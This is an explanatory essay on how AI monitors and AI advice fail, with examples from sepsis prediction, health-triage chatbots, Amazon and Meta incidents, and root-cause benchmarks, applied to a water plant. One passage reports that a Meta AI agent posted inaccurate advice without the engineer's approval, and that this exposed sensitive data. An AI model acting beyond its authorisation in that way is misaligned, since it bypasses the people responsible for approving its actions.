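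In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of stays, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute.

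Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the model's negative predictive value as 95%, meaning that 95% of hospital stays without an alert involved no sepsis. But about 93% of all stays involved no sepsis, so a model that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time. A hospital that judged the model by its negative predictive value could easily have overlooked that it missed two in three sepsis cases.

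Epic's own figures were better, and part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but relies on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. A common measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The Michigan figure was 63%, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 47% to 83% across outside tests.

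Those figures are for the original version of Epic's model. Epic released version 2, which hospitals can tune to their own patients, in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The same measure ranged from 82% to 92%, and version 2 performed better than the original at every site. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, compared with 95 on version 2.

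The improved model, too, can have a very high negative predictive value while missing many cases. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and missed 40%. At that setting, clean results were still right 97% to 99% of the time. A hospital could miss fewer cases by accepting more false alerts.

The 40% miss rate leaves out two groups of patients. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they were counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of cases there in time. The second group, which includes the worst misses, is patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The researchers identified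 sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient counted as not having sepsis if the model gave no alert and the doctors also failed to suspect an infection. Alerts may also have prompted some of the orders that made a case count as sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions.

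Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that last problem by running version 2 for over five months without showing clinicians the results. It scored patients across 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Between 2,366 and 5,832 of those visits counted as sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used. Other organisations could run a similar test before relying on a monitor, but a hospital has to define a miss before it can measure how many there are.

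### Missed emergencies in AI health advice

The same difficulty has come up in tests of AI systems that advise the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race and sex, which produced 960 responses. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

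These 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high and called this an early sign of poor breathing, but played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. The response contained the information needed for the right answer, so a reader who understood it might have caught the error.

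Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the 52%. The original test had required a single letter from A to D and forbidden clarifying questions. They gave the four descriptions, without the variations, to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original instructions, 17% of the answers were too low. With the descriptions rewritten in a patient's words, 50% were too low when the models could answer freely and 21% when they had to answer with a letter.

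Most of that gap seems to come from advice that can't be expressed as a single letter. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two AI judges often scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample thought such answers were safe, and doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient. But each format produced new answers, so the researchers could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. They also did not test ChatGPT Health itself. I think the two studies together show that these systems sometimes understate the urgency of less obvious emergencies, but neither gives a usable estimate of how often this happens to real users.

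*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, is more reassuring. In the studies it covers, the tools gave between 2% and 17% of patients too little urgency, and no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. But these rates come from samples of 126 to 877, which are small for detecting rare but serious harm. The researchers may also miss a patient who stays at home on an AI's advice, gets worse and turns up elsewhere.

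### Checking for misses at the water plant

The most direct test is to plant known faults and see whether the monitor reports them. An engineer could put an altered program on a spare controller, or send commands from an unregistered laptop to a pump that is out of service. The supervisor has to know about the test, and the engineer has to remove the fault afterwards. A few successes prove little, because a monitor that misses one fault in ten still has a 35% chance of finding ten out of ten planted faults. With 30 planted faults, the chance of finding them all falls to about 4%.

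The faults also need to vary in difficulty. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. If they had tested only those, they would have concluded that it handled emergencies perfectly. Before planting the faults, the team should agree on what counts as detection, such as whether a low-priority note in the log is enough. Even a well-designed set covers only the attacks that the engineers could think of.

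Another test is to check a sample of the cases the monitor passed against evidence it did not use, such as the comparison between a controller's program and the stored copy. This works well when misses are fairly common. If 1% to 3% of patients with a clean sepsis score turn out to have sepsis, 100 of their records chosen at random will contain one to three missed cases on average. At the water plant, a random sample of 100 clean results has only a 1% chance of including the one that was wrong. Wu and colleagues likewise say that reviewing samples of medical advice cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. The operators would do better to pick controllers that came close to setting off an alarm, send the monitor little data, or share a connection with one known to be compromised. They would be more likely to find a miss this way, but they could not use the selection to estimate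 the overall miss rate.

The team can also ask what they would see if the monitor had missed something, and how soon.

| Missed problem | Where it would show | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder stops a supply pump | Falling pressure in the streets | Minutes |
| An intruder makes a dosing pump add too much chlorine | The next laboratory sample | Up to a day |
| An intruder watches the network and changes nothing | Possibly a review of logins | Months, if ever |

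The operators then compare the delay with how long the harm would take. Low pressure shows up quickly enough for someone to start another pump. The chlorine could reach people's homes before the laboratory result comes back, so the operators rely almost entirely on the monitor for the chlorine pump. They could take samples more often or install a chlorine sensor with its own alarm. If a miss would leave no visible sign, staff will probably find it only by looking for it. Staff who rarely inspect equipment themselves may also become worse at recognising signs of a fault.

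Finally, the plant should keep at least one alarm that works without the AI, such as a float switch in the storage tank that sounds a siren when the water gets too high. The monitor misses 10% of an intruder's attempts to overflow the tank. If the switch fails 5% of the time, and its failures are independent of the monitor's, both fail in only 0.5% of attempts. But if the switch sends its signal through the pump's controller, an intruder who has taken over the controller can block it, and the 0.5% no longer holds. The siren therefore needs its own wiring and power supply. Staff also need to test the switch periodically by lifting the float by hand, because a silent siren can also mean the switch is broken.

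## Incorrect assumptions: sound reasoning from a false premise

If an operator takes a silent siren as proof that the tank is safe, they are assuming that the float switch works. AI recommendations depend on similar assumptions, and a single false one can make a careful analysis wrong.

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, it is valid to argue that a laptop belongs to an intruder because it is missing from the approved list and any laptop missing from the list belongs to an intruder. If the laptop actually belongs to a contractor and nobody registered it, the premise about missing laptops is false and the conclusion is wrong. Rereading the argument will not reveal the error, so somebody has to find out whose laptop it is. For the same reason, it helps little to have a second AI check the first one's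 reasoning against the same documents, since the reasoning is valid and the second AI would probably find no mistake in it.

### Where false premises come from

Documents often go out of date without anyone noticing, because an old page looks much like a current one. Advice can also be right, but for a different machine or setting. The 9-volt supply in Yang and colleagues' test was safe for one circuit board and too strong for another from the same manufacturer. An AI asked about a pump controller might describe the model in its manuals even though the plant has installed a newer one.

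Any system trained on past data relies on the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. Epic's original sepsis model, for example, did much worse at some hospitals than at others. If the water plant's monitor was trained only on data from April to September, that data doesn't show how the pumps run in a hard frost, so the monitor might report their winter pattern as tampering.

Two other premises concern how much damage a mistake could do. One is that a usable backup exists. An AI may recommend wiping a controller and reloading its program from the stored copy, but if that copy predates last year's refit, reloading it restores the wrong settings. The other is that a permission is narrow. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) for an interruption to its cloud service that involved its AI coding tool Kiro.

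Most recommendations need several premises to hold at once, so small doubts add up. If a recommendation depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is only 60%. At 99% each, it is 90%. Real premises are rarely independent, which makes the overall chance better than this calculation suggests, but a single outdated document, such as an old network map, can make several premises wrong at once.

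### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. In one of them, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says it has dealt with the problem and updated its internal guidance.

The false premise was that the wiki still described how things worked. Amazon has not disclosed what the page covered, how old it was or what the engineer did. The word "inferred" suggests that the advice may not have appeared on the page. If so, a second premise was that what the page described also applied to the engineer's task, though this is a guess from one verb.

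The engineer could have checked the page's revision date or asked the team that runs the system whether the page was still correct. Comparing the advice with the system's current settings would have been better, because a recent edit may only have corrected a spelling mistake. People who read a wiki directly may notice an old date or the name of a system that no longer exists. An AI tool's answer may omit those clues, so it helps if the tool links to the page and gives its date.

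Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon is partly right, since the same outdated page could have misled an engineer who had no AI tool. But the page did harm only when the engineer relied on it, and that happened through the tool. Tighter limits on what one engineer's mistake could affect would have made the outage smaller, but they would not have improved the tool's advice.

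The press reports cover more than this one incident. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of internal briefings that described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* adds that the briefing note listed the use of generative AI tools whose safeguards were not yet fully established as a contributing factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March. The first version linked "GenAI-assisted changes" to a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting.

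Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Both accounts could be accurate, because Amazon was describing outages over about a week, while the document reportedly covered months.

The Financial Times and Amazon contradict each other on one point. The newspaper reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon says it introduced no such rule. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. That could mean something short of formal approval, so part of the dispute may be about wording.

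For about six hours on 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices and account details. Amazon attributed this outage, the largest, to a software deployment, so the wiki should not be blamed for it. Amazon has not said which outage followed from the wiki advice.

The wiki story comes from Amazon alone. The company has an interest in playing down AI's part in its outages, so its admission that an AI tool gave bad advice is probably reliable. Its claim that this happened only once is harder for an outsider to judge.

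### The forum answer at Meta

Meta has not disclosed whether its AI agent's error came from a false premise or, if so, which one. The Information first reported the incident in March 2026, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. An agent can take actions as well as answer questions, and this one posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

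An employee then acted on the advice, which was inaccurate. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies this employee as the one who had asked the question. For almost two hours, engineers had access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a fuller statement to The Verge, in which a spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson said the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, because a footer identified it as one, and the employee's own reply on the thread showed this. The spokesperson added that the engineer who acted on the answer would have avoided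 the problem by knowing better or doing "other checks", but didn't specify which. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report also mentioned additional, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach.

Meta has published neither the question nor the advice. The agent may have relied on an old instruction or given advice meant for a different system. Landymore attributes the incident partly to hallucination, meaning the AI made something up, but the published details do not establish that.

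Whatever the advice was, the employee must have falsely assumed that the change would not give anyone new access to the data, unless they meant to expose it. They could have tested this assumption without understanding the agent's reasoning. For example, they could have made the change on a test system and compared who could open the data before and after, or tried to open the data from an account that should not have access.

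The employee may also have assumed that a colleague had read the answer before it appeared. A footer marking a post as automated does not show whether a person has checked it. The engineer who consulted the agent had not approved this post. Meta did not say in its statement whether the employee who acted on the post knew that, but the employee could have found out by messaging the engineer.

Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. Restricting what an AI can do by itself therefore gives limited protection if employees with wider permissions carry out its advice.

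Meta is probably right that another check would have prevented the incident, but the same could be said of almost any incident afterwards. It is hard to know beforehand which of many premises to check.

### Two older methods for finding assumptions

Around the end of the Cold War, RAND, a non-profit American research institute, developed one method for checking plans for the US Army. The army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which works badly when the world changes abruptly. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the alternative, which starts from an existing plan and identifies the assumptions behind it. The paper defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and calls it important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan.

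Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces "important" with "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if future events could overturn it, and planners concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. His running example is a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable on a first date, but fairly safe if the guest is the planner's spouse and Friday is the spouse's birthday.

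For each such assumption, the planners look for three things:

- A signpost is an event that would show the assumption failing, such as a forecast of rain for the evening on the patio.
- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as having an unreliable car repaired before the dinner.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

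The hardest assumptions to deal with are those nobody has written down. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Other assumptions start out explicit but become part of standard procedures, and people forget they were ever assumptions. That may well be how an internal wiki or a network map comes to mislead people years later.

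There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar concedes that it is difficult to count surprises that never happened. The main test Dewar and colleagues offer is whether planners find the method useful, but planners may like a method that does not improve their plans.

Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the key assumptions check, one of the techniques in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. They write down the assumptions that guide their interpretation of the evidence and question each one. The purpose is to expose the reasoning so that colleagues can challenge biases that an analyst working by intuition might never notice.

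An AI recommendation relies on assumptions about the present, for example that the network map is correct, and about the future, for example that the pump will keep running after the operators isolate its controller. Plant operators can often check assumptions about the present much more easily than army planners or intelligence analysts can, because the operators can inspect the plant themselves.

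### Testing the premises at the water plant

Combining the two methods gives a procedure of five steps:

1. List the premises of the recommendation, stated and unstated.
2. Mark those whose failure would reverse the recommendation.
3. Find the evidence for each marked premise, and the date of that evidence.
4. Verify the critical ones at the source.
5. Before acting, name a sign that would show a premise failing afterwards.

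To find the unstated premises, the operators can go through the recommendation in order, from the data to the expected result, and ask at each step what has to be true for the next to follow. They can also imagine that they have isolated the controller and the night has gone badly, then ask what would explain it. They should look especially hard at the proposed action because, as Dewar notes, a plan for dealing with a threat often introduces assumptions that were not part of the original analysis. For example, isolating the controller safely depends on whether the pump can run under local control, which was irrelevant to deciding whether there was an intruder.

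Suppose the monitor's alert correctly gives the network address of a compromised controller, and the plant's two-year-old map assigns that address to the north pump. Last spring an engineer swapped two controllers without updating the map, so the address now belongs to the south pump. Operators who trust the map will disconnect a healthy controller at the north pump and leave the intruder in control of the south pump, much as the crew at Liberty's drilling site isolated the wrong process system.

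The operators' list might look like this:

| Premise | What follows if it is false | Evidence and its date | Check at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address belongs to the north pump | They isolate the wrong controller | Network map, two years old | Read the address on the controller itself |
| The pump has local control | The pump stops or runs unregulated | Installation manual, 2019 | Find the hand switch and try it |
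| Nobody is doing maintenance | They interrupt a contractor's work | Tonight's schedule | Phone the contractor |
| The stored program is current | They can still isolate, but must not reload the copy | File saved last year | Ask the engineer about later changes |
| The intrusion began tonight | They isolate anyway | Monitor's log | None needed before acting |

If any of the first three premises is false, the operators should not isolate the north pump's controller as recommended. The fourth affects what they do later. The fifth matters to whoever investigates the intrusion, but checking it can wait until morning.

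A document's age matters less than whether anything has changed since someone last compared it with the equipment. A ten-year-old drawing is fine if nobody has touched the pipes since, while a map from last week is wrong if an engineer swapped two controllers yesterday. If the plant keeps no record of changes, the operators can't tell from the control room whether anything has changed, and should treat the map as doubtful.

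Checking at the source means looking at the equipment or asking someone with direct knowledge of it. Three documents that agree may all be copied from one old map, and an AI's summary of that map adds no evidence about the controllers.

The assumption that staff can control a pump locally may be wrong. A manual may describe a hand switch that an electrician has since removed, or the switch may work but leave the pump with no signal to stop it when the tank is full. Local control matters whether or not an alert is true, so the plant should test the hand switches on a quiet afternoon, well before any alert, and write the test date beside each one.

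Operators may not have time to check everything during an alert. They can begin with the phone call, which takes a few minutes, while someone drives to the pump. They can also look for an action that depends on fewer unverified premises, such as blocking the unrecognised laptop across the whole network once they have ruled out the contractor. That would work even if the map is wrong and the pump has no local control.

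If the operators do isolate the controller, two signs would quickly show them that a premise was false. If the laptop's commands keep reaching the address in the alert, the operators have disconnected the wrong device. If the pressure in the streets falls, the pump is not working properly without the network. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost has to be unambiguous and must not result from an attempt to mislead. An intruder in control of the pump could make its controller report a normal speed, so the operators should rely on a separate pressure gauge or on the person standing next to the pump. They should also agree in advance on a response, such as starting the standby pump if the pressure stays below a set level for five minutes.

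### Is there any end to the premises?

An obvious objection is that no list of premises is complete. The operators assume that the electricity will stay on, that the person who answers the phone is the contractor, and that the pressure gauge works. The checks have premises too, since reading the address on the controller helps only if the controller displays it correctly. A team that tried to list every premise might not finish before the intruder emptied the tank.

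The usual reply is that a premise needs checking only if its failure would change the action. Dewar accepts that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, but most are either not load-bearing or not vulnerable. The same rule limits how thoroughly to check each premise. If the operators would already isolate the controller at 95% confidence that the map is right, they gain nothing by raising their confidence to 99%.

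This reply deals well with long lists, but not with a premise missing from the list, because the operators cannot ask whether its failure would matter. They may also misjudge the premises they do list. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940 trying to imagine how a war might start. One of them questions the crucial assumption by suggesting a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, but the others dismiss the idea without examining it.

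A short trial of the action can partly make up for this. The operators could disconnect the controller for two minutes while a colleague stands at the pump, ready to run it by hand. That would test the map and the local control together. It would also test premises nobody had thought of, but only those whose failure shows within two minutes. If a tank takes three hours to overflow, the trial would miss the problem. The trial might also alert an intruder that someone had noticed him, though isolating the controller permanently would carry the same risk.

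### Asking the AI what it has assumed

The quickest way to start a list of assumptions is to ask the AI for one, and it will often name premises that a tired operator would forget. However, the list may be incomplete. If the AI has taken a statement from a wiki as fact, there may be nothing in its material to show that the statement is an assumption. It also cannot use information it never received, such as that an electrician removed the hand switch last month. Finally, the AI generates the list as new output rather than from a record of how it reached its recommendation, so the list may include sensible assumptions that played no part in the recommendation and omit one that decided it.

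The faulty explanations in Yang and colleagues' circuit-board test and the omissions in Wu and colleagues' medical cases indirectly support this caution. But neither test required a model to list its assumptions, and stronger systems might do this much better.

People also overlook assumptions in their own plans. Dewar reports that his method typically uncovers at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions left implicit in the plan, often to the planners' amazement. He recommends showing the list to someone new, with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." The new reader then tends to add whatever seems obviously missing. At the water plant, the best reader is probably the technician who services the pump, because she would know whether it still has a hand switch.

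## Misleading correlations: treating the wrong thing as the cause

The technician can see whether the pump has a hand switch, but she can't see whether the laptop made the pump change speed, because the logs show only a correlation between the two. An AI that infers a cause from such a correlation may predict very well and still recommend an action that does nothing or makes things worse.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor guide to action

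Suppose the plant has records for 1,000 nights. On 20 of them a power dip restarted both the pump and the plugged-in maintenance laptop. On another 5 nights a technician connected the laptop for routine work and the pump ran normally. On 10 nights the pump changed speed for other reasons while the laptop was off.

| | Pump changed speed | Pump ran normally | Share with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
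| Laptop connected | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Laptop did not connect | 10 | 965 | 1% |

A connection from the laptop predicts a change of speed extremely well. But if the operators blocked the laptop for good, the power would still dip, so the pump would still change speed on 30 nights in 1,000. It would change speed about as often if they connected the laptop every night.

So the chance of a change is 80% on a night when the laptop happens to connect, but only 3% if somebody connects it on purpose. Textbooks on causation write these as P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), where X is the connection and Y is the change of speed. The operators can read P(Y | X) from the logs, but to estimate P(Y | do(X)) they need an experiment or some knowledge of what affects what. A longer log would not help, since 100,000 nights of the same kind would still give 80%.

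### Where misleading correlations come from

The power dip is a common cause, meaning it produces both of the things that appear linked. An update to the controller's firmware (its built-in software) could do the same, because it may change both the messages the controller sends and how quickly it brings the pump up to speed. The monitor would then detect unfamiliar traffic and odd pump behaviour together, just as it would if an intruder had taken over the controller.

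Sometimes what looks like the cause is actually the effect. Suppose a standby pump starts automatically whenever water pressure in the street mains falls. In the logs, low pressure and a running standby pump nearly always appear together. An AI that mistook the pump for the cause might recommend switching it off, which would make the pressure fall further.

The way people collect data can also create a pattern that does not exist in the full set of cases, an error called selection bias. Suppose controllers with old firmware glitch every day, and staff save a day's log only when something looks odd. Of 10,000 daily checks, 1,000 are on old firmware and 9,000 on new, and an intruder has compromised one controller in 1,000 in each group. Staff save all 1,000 logs from the old firmware, one of which shows a compromise, but only the 9 logs from the new firmware that show one. An AI trained on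 the saved logs would find a compromise in 0.1% of the old-firmware cases and 100% of the new ones, and might recommend going back to the old version.

When a system records many measurements, some will change during an incident by chance. If the plant tracks 500 measurements, and each has a 1% chance of moving unusually during an incident for unrelated reasons, about five will do so. If they move independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. An AI looking for a measurement that changed at the right moment will nearly always find one. Even if the true cause is among the 500 and certain to move, someone who picked at random from the measurements that moved would choose the right one only about 20% of the time.

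A second incident of the same kind makes coincidences much easier to rule out. An unrelated measurement has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of moving both times, so the chance that any of the 500 will is about 5%. Real measurements are not independent, though. One burst pipe can move 30 gauges at once, and the same 30 will move when the next pipe bursts. A cluster of incidents can also mislead people, as with the outages of November 2026, whose timing suggested a single cause.

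Finally, a model may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that separates the cases in its training data but has no lasting connection with the problem. If the vendor's testers used one laptop to compromise all the controllers in the training and test recordings, the monitor could score well by recognising that laptop. It would then miss an intruder who used a different one, and the vendor's results would not show this weakness.

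### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem from a large research project in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

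Another system in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that doctors, when asked about the rule, added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner.

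More data from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed the rule. In a sense asthma did lower these patients' risk, because it led doctors to treat them more aggressively. But a hospital that followed the rule and sent asthma patients home would have taken away that treatment, so it would have been a mistake to assume that their risk would stay low.

The researchers knew how to remove the asthma rule from a neural network, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more aggressive care and so look safe to send home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma rule, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

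Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. Reading a model lets experts catch a false pattern that looks wrong to them, but one that agrees with what doctors already believe would be much harder to catch.

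### How well language models find root causes

Software is a good place to measure this kind of error because researchers can break something on purpose and so know the true cause. A large web service consists of many small programs that call one another. When one fails, the programs that depend on it slow down or report errors, so finding the root cause means telling the original fault from its symptoms.

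Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests language models on 335 failures from three business systems, with more than 68 GB of logs and other records. Depending on the question, the model has to identify when the fault began, which component failed, why it failed, or some combination of these. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues ran five newer models on all 335 failures.

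Several later tests use other cases. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) has 59 tasks about incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 deliberately injected failures, which made it possible to label the route each fault took. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 cases chosen from eight public datasets.

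| Test | Models | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best at the time | Everything the question asked for | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues, February 2026 | Five models | Time, component and reason | 4% to 13% |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, the best of those tested | Every cause found, with marks off for extra ones | 47% |
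| Fang and colleagues, June 2026 | Average of 11 models | The exact set of causes | 21% |
| Bi and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, the best run | The component named first | 89% |

Part of the jump to 89% comes from easier marking, since the model only had to name the right component. Bi and colleagues also screened 542 cases and rejected 194, often because the records contained no evidence of the fault or because something else was already wrong. An operator can't reject a live incident on those grounds. Better models also account for some of the rise. On the same 90 cases, the coding agent Codex averaged 69% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna and 87% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

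Even strong models still solve well under half of the cases in the original OpenRCA, according to *DataTrace* (November 2026). The best earlier results that Gopal and Krishnan (2026) found, in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, were 34% to 47%, depending on the system, from a model that had a file of rules for handling faults. Without the file, it scored 10% to 16%. Gopal and Krishnan also wrote rules from a model's failures on one installation of an online shop and gave them to the model for a second installation, where the share of cases it solved rose from 14% to 36%. A general model that knows little about a particular water plant might therefore do much worse than its published scores suggest.

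Mistaking a symptom for the cause is a typical error. Kim and colleagues found it in 40% of their 1,675 runs, usually because the model settled on the first anomaly it met. In 71% of runs the model misread what the data meant, and in 19% it accepted a finding without checking it against another source. In 70 of the cases, they warned Claude Sonnet 4 about these errors beforehand, but it acknowledged the warnings and then made the same mistakes. The models in this study are now old, so the rates may well be lower today.

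In one case described by Bi and colleagues, a fault in an online shop cut off the program that tracks inventory. That program reported no errors, but the requests it received fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. The shopping-cart program, which could no longer reach it, produced hundreds of error messages. Two AI systems with hand-designed procedures wrongly named the cart program as the cause. One never read the logs because its procedure didn't include that step. The other looked only at the calls each program received, so it overlooked the inventory program, which had stopped receiving any. Three simpler set-ups, which left the reasoning to the model, all named the inventory program.

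Models can also name the right component without correctly explaining how it caused the failure. In OpenRCA 2.0, they identified at least one true cause in 76% of cases but connected it to the symptoms by a verified route in only 61.5%, so about one in five of these partly correct diagnoses lacked a verified explanation. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which users could not upload files. The model described the symptom correctly but blamed a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. Automatic marking still gave the answer a high score because much of its wording matched the correct answer. People can make the same mistake, since an accurate description of the symptoms reads a lot like a diagnosis.

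Investigating longer does not reliably improve a diagnosis. On ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, most of them fairly small, and found that withholding the records of calls between programs often made the diagnoses more accurate. Both results are consistent with extra data bringing extra coincidences, although weaker models may just get lost in long records.

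Running the same model several times is an easy way to catch some errors. Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on the same cases, and it got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. If two runs give an operator different causes, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because the model got some cases wrong every time.

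*Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) points out that engineers often read the overall winner of such a test as a recommendation for their own system, though a different method may work better there. None of these tests involves pumps, so the water plant would learn more by trying a model on its own past incidents whose causes are now known.

### Testing a suspected cause at the water plant

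The quickest test is to check which event came first. If the pump changed speed before the laptop connected, the laptop did not cause the change. In the online shop, the logs show the inventory program answering requests until 01:59:22 and the cart's first refusal at 01:59:23, which is consistent with the inventory program failing first. This test works only if the clocks agree. Kim and colleagues found timing errors in 23% of runs, mostly because the model had confused time zones.

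The earliest anomaly may not be the cause, because an unrelated measurement may have moved first by coincidence. Gopal and Krishnan had told their model to favour the anomaly that began earliest. When they removed that instruction, the number of cases it solved rose from 11 to 19. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to use timing mainly to rule causes out.

The operators can also check whether commands for larger increases produce larger increases in pump speed, as they should if the laptop controls the pump. The same jump in speed after every kind of command would be evidence that the laptop is not the cause. However, power dips could also produce a graded pattern if deeper dips disturb both devices more. The test also can't rule out the laptop when the only command is to stop the pump, because that command has no gradations.

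A negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect, is often more informative. Suppose one pump at the plant has no network connection, so nobody can reach it from a laptop. If it changed speed at the same moment as the others, something else was probably responsible, and the power supply is an obvious candidate.

If 12 controllers received the firmware update and all 12 now send the unfamiliar messages, while 8 that did not receive it send none, the update probably explains the traffic. The operators should still check that the update came from the manufacturer, because an intruder could have tampered with the file. They can compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the manufacturer publishes.

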